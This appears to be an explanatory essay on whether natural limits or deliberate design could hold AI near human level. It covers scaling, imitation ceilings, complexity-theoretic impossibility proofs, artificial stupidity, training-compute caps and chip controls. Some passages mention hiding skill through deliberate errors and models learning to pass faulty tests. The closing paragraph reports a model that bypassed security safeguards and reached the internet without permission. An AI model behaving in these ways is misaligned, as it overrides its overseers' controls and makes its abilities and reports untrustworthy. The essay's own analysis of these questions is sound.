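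There are good reasons not to call this a small general reasoner. Its training included the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, in hundreds of recoloured and rotated versions, so it had practised the rules it would need. The ARC Prize Foundation had already examined a forerunner, the 27-million-parameter Hierarchical Reasoning Model, in 2025. That model scored 41% with the full training set and 31% when the foundation trained it only on the examples from the test puzzles. Most of its success therefore came from fitting those puzzles rather than from what it had learned on others. Jolicoeur-Martineau's method also works on Sudoku and mazes, but each needs a separately trained network.

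With the right structure, a small system such as the bee or the Tiny Recursive Model can learn a surprisingly abstract rule after a lot of practice on a narrow problem. Learning such a rule therefore does not require a large system. Neither example shows that a small system can hold many such rules and choose among them when it meets something new.

### What size and long time spans contribute

In language models, reasoning improves with size. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran a fairly controlled comparison in 2025. It trained several sizes of model from one family on the same worked solutions, written by its large reasoning model R1, and tested them on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students.

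| Parameters | AIME 2024 problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% |
| 32 billion | 72.6% |

The smallest model can clearly do some difficult reasoning, and the gains shrink towards the bottom of the table. But the 7-billion-parameter model solves almost twice as many problems as the smallest after the same training. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from better reasoning. Someone who remembers the right theorem can often solve a contest problem, and a larger network can store more theorems. The letter sequences that Hernández-Orallo used in 2026 raise the same difficulty, because a solver that has never learned the order of the chemical elements cannot continue H, H, L, B by reasoning alone.

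A stored concept such as "prime number" or "container" is both a fact about the world and a tool for reasoning about new problems. A system with few concepts might work out each one it needs from scratch, but it would be slow, and it would run out of memory on some problems before it finished. The number of concepts therefore affects a system's capability, meaning how difficult a task it can manage, but need not affect its generality, meaning how evenly it succeeds on tasks below that limit.

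The claim about scale is strongest for long plans. An agent that has three possible actions at each moment and must plan 20 moments ahead faces 3²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 billion. If it instead has concepts for stretches of activity lasting five moments, and chooses among ten of them each time, it makes only four choices and faces 10⁴ possible sequences, or 10,000. Ruthenis's chess player does this by thinking about a strategy. Faster hardware helps much less, because each additional moment triples the number of sequences.

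A system whose concepts cover only short periods can therefore reason generally about problems that unfold over seconds or minutes, yet be helpless with those that take a month. This seems true of many animals. But how far ahead an animal's behaviour is useful doesn't show how far ahead its concepts extend. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn benefits in winter, but an inherited urge to bury nuts would produce the same behaviour in a squirrel with no concept of winter. To find out whether the squirrel plans, an experimenter would have to change the problem, for example by making buried food spoil, and see whether the squirrel changes its behaviour before winter.

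## Is there a natural limit that would stop machines at or below human level?

If a squirrel can reason generally, a machine could do so too and still fall well short of a person. A natural limit would be some fact about computation, learning or the physical world that kept the machine there whatever its builders did. Many well-known doubts about AI are weaker than this, because they concern the methods of their day. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list from about 2019 by the research group AI Impacts, collects such doubts. Critics had argued, for example, that training would need more data than anyone could gather, and that existing methods could not produce causal models or common sense. The list also cites problems that had defeated researchers for decades, including open-ended question-answering and controlling a robot arm. Language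 models have since become good at answering questions, while robot hands are still clumsy. But even if every doubt on the list had held up, a different method might have succeeded. A natural limit has to apply to methods nobody has invented yet, or at least to every method that learns from human data.

### The imitation ceiling

A language model is trained to predict what a person would write next, including the mistakes. So even perfect training would seem to produce a model no better at chess or medicine than the people it learned from.

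*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows when this is true. For example, three chess players might each understand a different third of all positions. They play the best move in positions they understand, and elsewhere they pick at random from four moves, including the best one. Each player then finds the best move half the time, since 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. A model that learns from all three learns the average of their habits. In any position, one player is certain to find the best move and the other two each find it a quarter of the time, so the model gives it a probability of (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3, or 1/2, and gives the other three moves 1/6 each.

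If the model picks moves with these probabilities, it is right half the time, as often as each player, but it is right every time if it always picks the most probable move.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of both results. An average of several scores can't be higher than the best of them, so a model that faithfully reproduces a mixture of experts' answers can't beat the best expert. But developers can lower a setting called temperature to make the model choose its most probable answers more often. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always gives its top answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the people it learned from.

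To test this, they trained networks of 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free online chess site. The networks were given only the moves and results, without the rules or a view of the board. One network learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two networks played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their data. The third did not improve on the players it learned from.

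Their explanation is that weak players blunder in different ways, so a majority vote cancels many of the blunders. A player rated 1000 is a bit like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but the same relation doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. Consistent with this, they found that moves varied less in the games of the group that included stronger players. They also found that the gain came mostly from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

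Averaging raises the ceiling from the best individual to something like the combined judgement of a crowd. But a vote can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and Zhang and colleagues deny that their result is evidence of novel abstract reasoning.

### Answers that a program can check

Training can go beyond imitation. A chess program that plays against itself can learn from who wins, so nobody needs to know the best moves in advance. Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaZero, which learned this way, far surpassed Stockfish, an earlier champion program.

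Developers now use reinforcement learning in much the same way to train language models on mathematics and code. A model that initially solves a hard problem in one attempt out of a hundred might succeed in ten after some training, and later in most. The program that scores the attempts only has to check answers, which is often much easier than finding them. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take years, for example, but multiplying them to check the result takes a moment. Since the score doesn't depend on how well any person does, human skill doesn't limit how good the model can become.

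The method needs the model to succeed occasionally, because if every attempt fails there is nothing to reinforce. It also needs a reliable way to check whether an attempt succeeded. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems taken from real software projects, and a model passes if its code passes the project's tests. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that a strong model had often failed. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, report that 59.4% of them had serious flaws, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The share among all the problems is probably lower, since the audit focused on problems that were likely to have flaws. But a model trained against faulty tests learns to pass those tests, which may not be the same as writing good software.

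A subtler form of the ceiling may remain where no program can check the answer. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. These include metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), episodic memory, lifelong learning and emotional intelligence. A published argument contains the writer's conclusion, but it rarely shows when the writer began to doubt an earlier idea or which experience prompted the change. A model could learn to produce such conclusions without learning the process behind them, which would help explain why language models' abilities are so uneven. Mineault and colleagues don't treat this gap in current training data as permanent, and they outline a research programme to address it.

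### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much stronger claim. They present a mathematical proof that no feasible method can produce human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data. The problem, they argue, is intractable, which means that the work it requires grows explosively with its size. If a task of size n takes n² steps, then a task of size 100 takes 10,000. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, a task of the same size takes more than 10³⁰, which is beyond any computer.

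The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it, b. The examples come from a distribution, D, which captures how people behave. Van Rooij and colleagues make the job as easy as they can:

- The data contain no errors, and Dr Ingenia can draw as many fair samples as time allows.
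- Dr Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented.
- Some program that behaves in a human-like way is guaranteed to exist, and it fits in the available memory.
- The method only has to work now and then, and the program it produces only has to do slightly better than chance.

The last condition has an exact form. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and let B_s be the ones a person might show in situation s. A program A succeeds if

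Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, which is 5% if five behaviours out of a hundred would be human-like. ε(n) is the margin above chance, and n measures how complex the situations are. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Van Rooij and colleagues then link Dr Ingenia's task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. In that problem, someone receives a stream of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and must determine whether a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does meaningfully better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on these inputs and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would show that the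 labels were predictable, and repeated failure would show that they were not. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast method can do that, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia can't have one.

Van Rooij and her colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like until someone tests it rigorously. Van Rooij repeated the claim in 2026, stating in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* that technology companies won't get close to human-level cognition even with astronomical resources.

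Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof changes the meaning of D. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the task with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including one with labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no learner can cope with every such distribution. But human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can use, such as the rules people follow when they play chess.

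Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step still works, so the proof would imply that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, even though neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than medium grey.

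Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Networks designed for images learn about photographs far more easily than a blind search could, and a suitable design might do the same for human behaviour. Children give some reason to think so, because they learn human behaviour from modest experience, presumably helped by evolved biases.

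Other work supports Guerzhoy's main point. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) finds that several sceptical arguments rely on results about the hardest possible cases, which may differ greatly from typical ones. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) includes a small theorem about weighting a finite list of tasks. If any weights are allowed, an agent's lowest possible average score is its score on its worst task. An agent that does 99 tasks perfectly and fails the hundredth completely can therefore score zero. People would also fail if judged by their lowest possible average, so the choice of weights matters here as well.

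Even a repaired proof might not limit what machines can achieve. Dr Ingenia has to match what people do, but a machine can be better than people at something without resembling them. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess better than people do, yet would score badly as a model of how they play.

### A world that does not repeat itself

Landgrebe and Smith argue on different grounds that human-level AI is impossible. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so a computer can only reproduce what somebody can model. In their view, nobody can adequately model a human being in a natural and social environment, because that is what they call a complex system, one that keeps changing, depends on context and never settles into fixed patterns.

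The mathematical core of their argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a failure of ergodicity with a gamble from the work of Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average holding across many players grows by 5% a round. But a player who has one good round and one bad round ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, a loss of about 5% a round. If a vast number of players each started with £100, their average holding after 100 rounds would be about £13,000 because of a few enormous winners, while a typical player would have about 50p.

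A learning system trains on past data. Good results on similar data predict its future performance only if future data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, so no amount of past data is an adequate sample of it.

A common reply is that the brain is a physical system, and a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. This is a fair objection to simulating a brain particle by particle. But evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of one, and engineers trained language models to write grammatical English without equations for English grammar. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are partial models built this way, but they don't show that partial models must stop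 short of human performance.

People, too, can learn only from the past, with no guarantee that the future will resemble it. If the lack of a guarantee ruled out general reasoning, people couldn't reason generally either. Landgrebe and Smith describe themselves as strict materialists, so they can't say people avoid this problem through something non-physical.

If either argument worked, it would rule out an artificial rat as well as an artificial person. A rat in its surroundings is also a complex system, and the examples in Dr Ingenia's data could just as well record the behaviour of rats. So neither argument gives any reason to expect machines to reach human level and then stop.

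### Limits in the space of possible minds

A limit near human level would have to come from intelligence itself. The philosopher David Chalmers considers this possibility in *The Singularity* (2010), which examines an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine more intelligent than any person would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and so on. Chalmers describes three structural obstacles that might prevent this.

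Three kinds of limit could stop machines at or near human level. Humans may already be at or near the limit of intelligence. More intelligent systems may be possible, but humans may not be intelligent enough to create them. Or there may be diminishing returns, with each generation improving on its predecessor by less and less. If the first machine is 10% better than its designers, the next is 5% better than the first, the one after that is 2.5% better again, and the gains keep halving, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

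Only the first two obstacles would hold machines at human level. Chalmers doubts the first because he thinks it unlikely that human processing is near the physical limits. A brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, and a data centre has neither constraint. Even if Deutsch is right that people can already explain anything that can be explained, a machine with the same universal ability could have more speed and memory. The second obstacle looks practical rather than absolute because, as Chalmers points out, humans could at least imitate the process that produced them by running evolution on a computer, though this might take far too much computation.

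Chalmers also doubts that returns would diminish so quickly. He compares Alan Turing with an average person. Their brains may have differed only slightly, but Turing helped to invent the computer. A slight gain in ability can therefore lead to a very large gain in what someone designs. One example of a human genius can't establish how returns behave above the human range, but the evidence for a steep decline there is no better.

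François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, argues for slow progress in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, and that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. He also argues that people's circumstances limit what they achieve more than their brains do. He thinks most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions that took a whole civilisation a long time to build. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, but he thinks scientific progress has been roughly steady because each new discovery is harder than the last, and he expects this pattern to continue.

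He argues only against sudden, runaway improvement. A machine could improve slowly and still pass human level, and it could use the same books and tools that people do. His point about circumstances does matter in fields where progress depends on events that researchers can't speed up or repeat. A drug trial takes years however clever its designer is, and a brilliant economist can't rerun a recession. Mathematics depends on almost no such events, so if he is right, machines should advance much faster there than in medicine.

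### How wide is the human range?

Another approach is to look at what happened when machines reached human level in particular tasks. Scott Alexander described a puzzle about this in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If Yudkowsky's picture is right, an AI that took ten years to get from a mouse's level to a chimpanzee's might then go from an average person's level to Einstein's in a day.

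Go programs seemed to be limited to playing below professional level until March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In 1997, the best program had won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who gave it a large head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a head start.

But Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that such leaps were unusual. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Even in Go, programs had improved gradually before AlphaGo. Alexander added that self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst drivers and the best. If the gap between an average person and a genius is so small, it is strange that machines took decades to cross it.

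Alexander considers several explanations:

- Harmful mutations may spread people out. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, so people can vary a great deal even if their brains share nearly the same design. This is Grace's own suggestion.
- People may use their brains very inefficiently for games like chess, much as Moravec thought they do for sums. But driving uses the abilities that brains evolved for, and machines seemed to be slow there too.
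- Machines may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, so that their overall performance happens to fall within the human range. He finds it surprising that this would happen so often.
- Humans may be so far beyond other animals that even small differences between them are large. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that gained four points a year would reach the chimpanzee's score after five years and Einstein's after fifty.

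Alexander leans towards the last explanation, though he finds it shocking. A commenter on his post suggested a simpler one for chess. Early programs mostly examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth. With about 30 legal moves in a position, looking one move further takes about 30 times as much computation. If computing power doubles every two years, each extra move takes almost ten years to gain. Shortcuts speed this up, but exponential growth in computing power still adds depth only at a steady rate. AlphaGo, which learned to judge which moves were promising, improved much faster. On this account, chess took fifty years because the method was slow, and the fifty years are little evidence of how far a beginner is from a champion.

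Another commenter pointed out a selection bias. People organise contests between humans and machines only when both have a chance of winning. Nobody holds contests in adding up columns of figures, where machines passed through the human range almost immediately. The famous contests are therefore a poor guide to how long machines take to cross that range.

If crossing the range of human ability can take half a century, a machine that has been at roughly human level for several years may not have reached a limit. In chess and Go, programs eventually surpassed the best human players, which would be hard to explain if the top of that range were a natural barrier.

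### Mathematics and long tasks in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest test of whether a natural limit holds in serious intellectual work, which is less narrow than chess or Go. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, contains the benchmark's hardest, research-level problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

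The two scores are not strictly comparable, because *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) came after Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. But no plausible correction would account for a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

Landgrebe and Smith distrust benchmarks in general. They describe how test questions leak into training data, and how some models could guess the incorrect options that researchers had hidden from them in multiple-choice tests. Leading models also scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified but only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it first appeared. SWE-bench Pro included private code that the models were unlikely to have seen, but Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks were also longer and harder.

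New theorems are harder to dismiss in this way, because a proof that didn't exist before can't have leaked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that they include a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

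Much of this still needs checking. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors, and the work on the Hodge conjecture did not follow its standard procedure. Even for a proof in Lean, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Experts also have to judge how many of the results are important, and the number of successes doesn't show how often the model failed. But if even a modest share of the new results survives checking, a language model can do more in mathematics than repeat or average what people already know.

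The other evidence concerns longer work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reported a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the sixtyfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

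METR's chart can't show whether progress is now slowing down. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours". A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take a person that long, a failure rate that an employer would not accept from a worker. A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for two working days, because most jobs include tasks that METR doesn't test.

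Mathematics and software suit training with automatic checks. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but it can't check whether the theorem was worth proving or whether a program will be easy to change in three years. Landgrebe and Smith complain that AI often writes code that doesn't fit the design of the larger system, which causes outages or raises maintenance costs, although they find the models very effective when people review the output carefully. Existing tests may miss these weaknesses. Mineault and colleagues find that benchmarks concentrate on abilities that AI has already mastered. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, argues that intelligence involves far more than language and points to young children as evidence.

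Where answers can't be checked automatically, developers can ask people to judge them. People can often recognise work that is better than their own, as a reader can admire a novel without being able to write one. But they can't reliably reward improvements they don't notice, so machines may stay near human level for longer in these fields. This would be a weaker version of the imitation ceiling, and developers could raise it by using better measurements or waiting to see how decisions turn out.

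A squirrel's leap is also harder for a machine to practise than a proof. The result is easy to check, because the animal either lands on the branch or falls. But a robot has to make each leap in real time and may break when it misses, while a computer can check thousands of proofs at once. A simulation can speed up practice, but only if it reproduces how branches bend and how claws grip.

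## Could people keep AI systems at or below human level by design?

If nothing in nature holds machines at human level, people would have to keep them there. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered stunting, which means deliberately weakening an AI system, for example with slow hardware, little memory or restricted access to information. The EA Forum's entry on capability control groups stunting with boxing (isolating the system), incentives, and tripwires (tests that trigger a shutdown). All four restrict what a system can do rather than what goals it has.

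Bostrom thought it would be hard to stunt an AI system enough that it couldn't make itself more intelligent while keeping it useful, according to *superintelligence 13 capability control methods*, a page from a reading group on his book.

### Artificial stupidity

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose numerical limits for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) at or below human level. They call a system "artificially stupid" at a task when its designers limit it to match a person's ability. Video game designers already do this when they make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot, so that the player has time to notice the attack. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to limit an entire AGI in a similar way, so that it reasons generally but no better than an average person.

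| Resource | Estimate for people | Proposed limit for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | At most 10¹⁵ bits | About 10 megabytes, and never more than 10 gigabytes |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three items |
| Speed of decisions | Slower when there is more uncertainty between options | A delay that grows in the same way |
| Computation | At most 10¹⁷ operations per second | No more than a person uses |

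The storage limit is far below the brain's storage capacity because a machine might store knowledge more compactly. In 2018 the compressed text of English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy thought a machine with all of it permanently in memory could outclass any person.

They would also stop the machine from rewriting its own code and give it some human biases. A machine with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time and resources a plan will need, should be bad at planning a takeover, but it would also be bad at useful tasks such as planning a hospital's rota. They accept that some of these biases lead to irrational behaviour.

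*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) describes the approach as tuning the machine's hardware to match that of humans. But similar resources don't produce similar abilities. A network with seven billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes, well under the upper limit. DeepSeek's model of that size solved more than half of the mathematics contest problems it was given, which few adults could do. The lower limit, ten megabytes, would hold about 20 million such parameters, roughly twice as many as in the networks that wrote stories for toddlers. Between the two limits, systems go from writing such stories to solving contest problems, but no known setting gives a system an adult's mix of abilities.

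A limit on computation has the same problem, and nobody knows where to set it. The figure of 10¹⁷ operations per second is Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain, a thousand times Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also note that evolution may not have found the most efficient way to think, so a machine could do more than a person with the same number of operations. They conclude that designers would also have to specify the machine's algorithms and internal structure. Doing so would sacrifice much of the appeal of a resource limit, since an inspector can count operations far more easily than judge an algorithm.

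Designers could instead limit each skill separately, adding errors until the system does no better than an adult. They would need a list of every skill that matters, because a limit on chess would not stop the system from writing malicious software. The errors might also hide a skill without removing it. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine trying to pass for a person would get some sums wrong on purpose, though it could still do them correctly.

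Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge other weaknesses in their design. It assumes that the first general AI will be a network modelled on the brain, and its limits may be too tight for any system to reason generally.

### A million people's worth of thinking

Suppose, hypothetically, that designers solve all this and build a machine that reasons exactly as well as a typical adult. Its owner runs 100,000 copies, each at ten times human speed. In one hour, each copy does ten hours of thinking, so together they do

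100,000 × 10 = 1,000,000 hours of human thinking,

as much as a million people do in that hour. The copies also need no sleep. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so in a week the copies do as much as 4.2 million employees.

More thinking doesn't always bring better results. A million average adults might never prove a theorem that one good mathematician could. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them corrects fewer of them than a vote among different people would. Nor do extra copies help while the work is waiting for a laboratory experiment. But plenty of work divides easily, such as searching millions of lines of code for security flaws. An organisation that could put a million extra people on that job tomorrow would be very powerful, even if none of them was unusually clever.

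Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a person can do but much faster, collective superintelligence is made of many lesser minds, and quality superintelligence is far smarter than a person. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's limits on hardware address speed. Even if a machine thought no better or faster than an adult human, many copies of it could form a collective superintelligence, so people would also have to limit the number of copies.

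### Caps on training

Governments could more easily limit the computation used to train a model. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps such as a multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without permission.

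The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, and people could keep using existing AI models, including those that already beat experts at some things. New models under the cap could do so too. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each fragment of text, so a network with seven billion parameters could learn from

10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 7 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹³ fragments,

or about 24 trillion. That is plenty for a model the size of DeepSeek's contest solver.

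The cap would do little about copying, because it applies to training and not to inference, which means running an already trained model. Scher and colleagues write that if a model that can cause a catastrophe already exists, governments have to control inference as well, by more invasive means. This is one of their reasons for wanting to stop early.

### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues put the fall at a factor of three a year, using work by Ho and colleagues from 2024. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a fixed cap admits ten times as much effective compute after

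t = ln 10 / ln g years.

With g = 3, that is 2.1 years. Ho and colleagues estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months.

| Time for the requirement to halve | Fall in one year | Time until a fixed cap admits ten times the effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.4 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.9 years |

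These estimates come from language models built between 2012 and 2023, so the current rate could be outside the range, particularly now that AI systems help with the research. Even at the slowest estimated rate, a cap would lose most of its effect within four years.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed cap. If the compute needed to match it fell threefold each year, developers could have trained an equally capable model within the cap about 15 months later, in the spring of 2026.

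Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might have little warning of the next such invention.

### Revising the cap and controlling the chips

Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues' treaty allows this, and would require only a small number of governments to agree so that changes can happen quickly. But a lower cap is harder to enforce. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (specialised AI chips), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

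The limit would have to fall to about five chips to give the same protection after a year of threefold progress. After two years it would be fewer than two, and after three years a single chip would be too many. At some point inspectors would need to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong in any case.

*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* suggests that this point may already have passed. Its author reports that he, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Steve Byrnes all think a high-end personal computer could probably run AGI. These are guesses about algorithms that nobody has found, but if they are right, a hardware limit works only until somebody finds such an algorithm.

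Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better AI algorithms too, while still allowing specialised applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, few enough that governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, but without it governments would have to keep lowering the cap.

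Enforcement would start with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive ones from a concentrated supply chain, which makes controlling them more realistic than policing software. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) outlines a "Compute Pause Button" that would work through export controls and licences, or through hardware that lets authorised people or automatic mechanisms control large clusters. The technology is still immature. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant controls. They also warn that owners could probably defeat remote checks on chips whose location inspectors don't know.

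### Banning a combination instead of a level

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a different limit in *Keep The Future Human* (2025). He argues that the serious danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, high generality (breadth) and high autonomy (the ability to act independently), and that nobody should build such a system until they can guarantee it is secure. His practical measures begin with standard ways to track and verify the computing power that AI uses.

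Uneven capability is less of a problem for this proposal because the proposal doesn't try to hold every skill at human level. A program that predicts protein shapes can be far better at it than any biologist if it does nothing else. Aguirre calls such controllable systems "Tool AI". A robot with a squirrel's general reasoning also seems legal under the proposal, since it would be autonomous and fairly general but not highly intelligent.

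The weak point is that people can easily combine legal parts. For example, a short program that feeds a model's answers back to it as new instructions can turn a passive expert into an agent that acts on its own. A regulator would therefore have to judge both the product and what customers might build from it. One person with 100,000 copies of a permitted tool could also do a great deal of harm.

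Aguirre responds to competitive pressure in *Keep The Future Human* by arguing that people don't need the dangerous combination, because specialised tools can provide almost everything humanity wants from AGI. Eric Drexler made a related argument in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, that agents able to modify themselves extensively become less useful even as they become easier to build. An all-purpose agent adds less if separate tools already design drugs and write software.

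This may weaken the temptation to break the rule, but it would not keep AI at human level. Drexler expected such agents to emerge in a world that already had superintelligent-level capabilities. The leading AI companies have not settled for specialised tools either; their main products are general models that can act as agents.

### Who gains by breaking the limit

A company that slows its assistant to human speed loses customers to one that doesn't. Artificial stupidity is especially vulnerable to this competitive pressure because an engineer can remove a delay or a deliberate error in minutes. A training cap is harder to break because the company has to pay for a new training run and hide the chips. But breaking the cap also brings a larger reward if the result is the most capable model in the world.

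The same holds between countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without making others stop, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt any project that defies the treaty. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this.

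Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks companies can lead one another to be more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes telling new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is unconvinced. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race as well. Recruiting pressure can spread a safety practice that is easy to adopt, but there is little reason to expect it to make a company give up its best model.

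### What companies and governments did in 2026

Several developers held back during 2026. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August and restarted it on 28 August. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. The same month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in tests.

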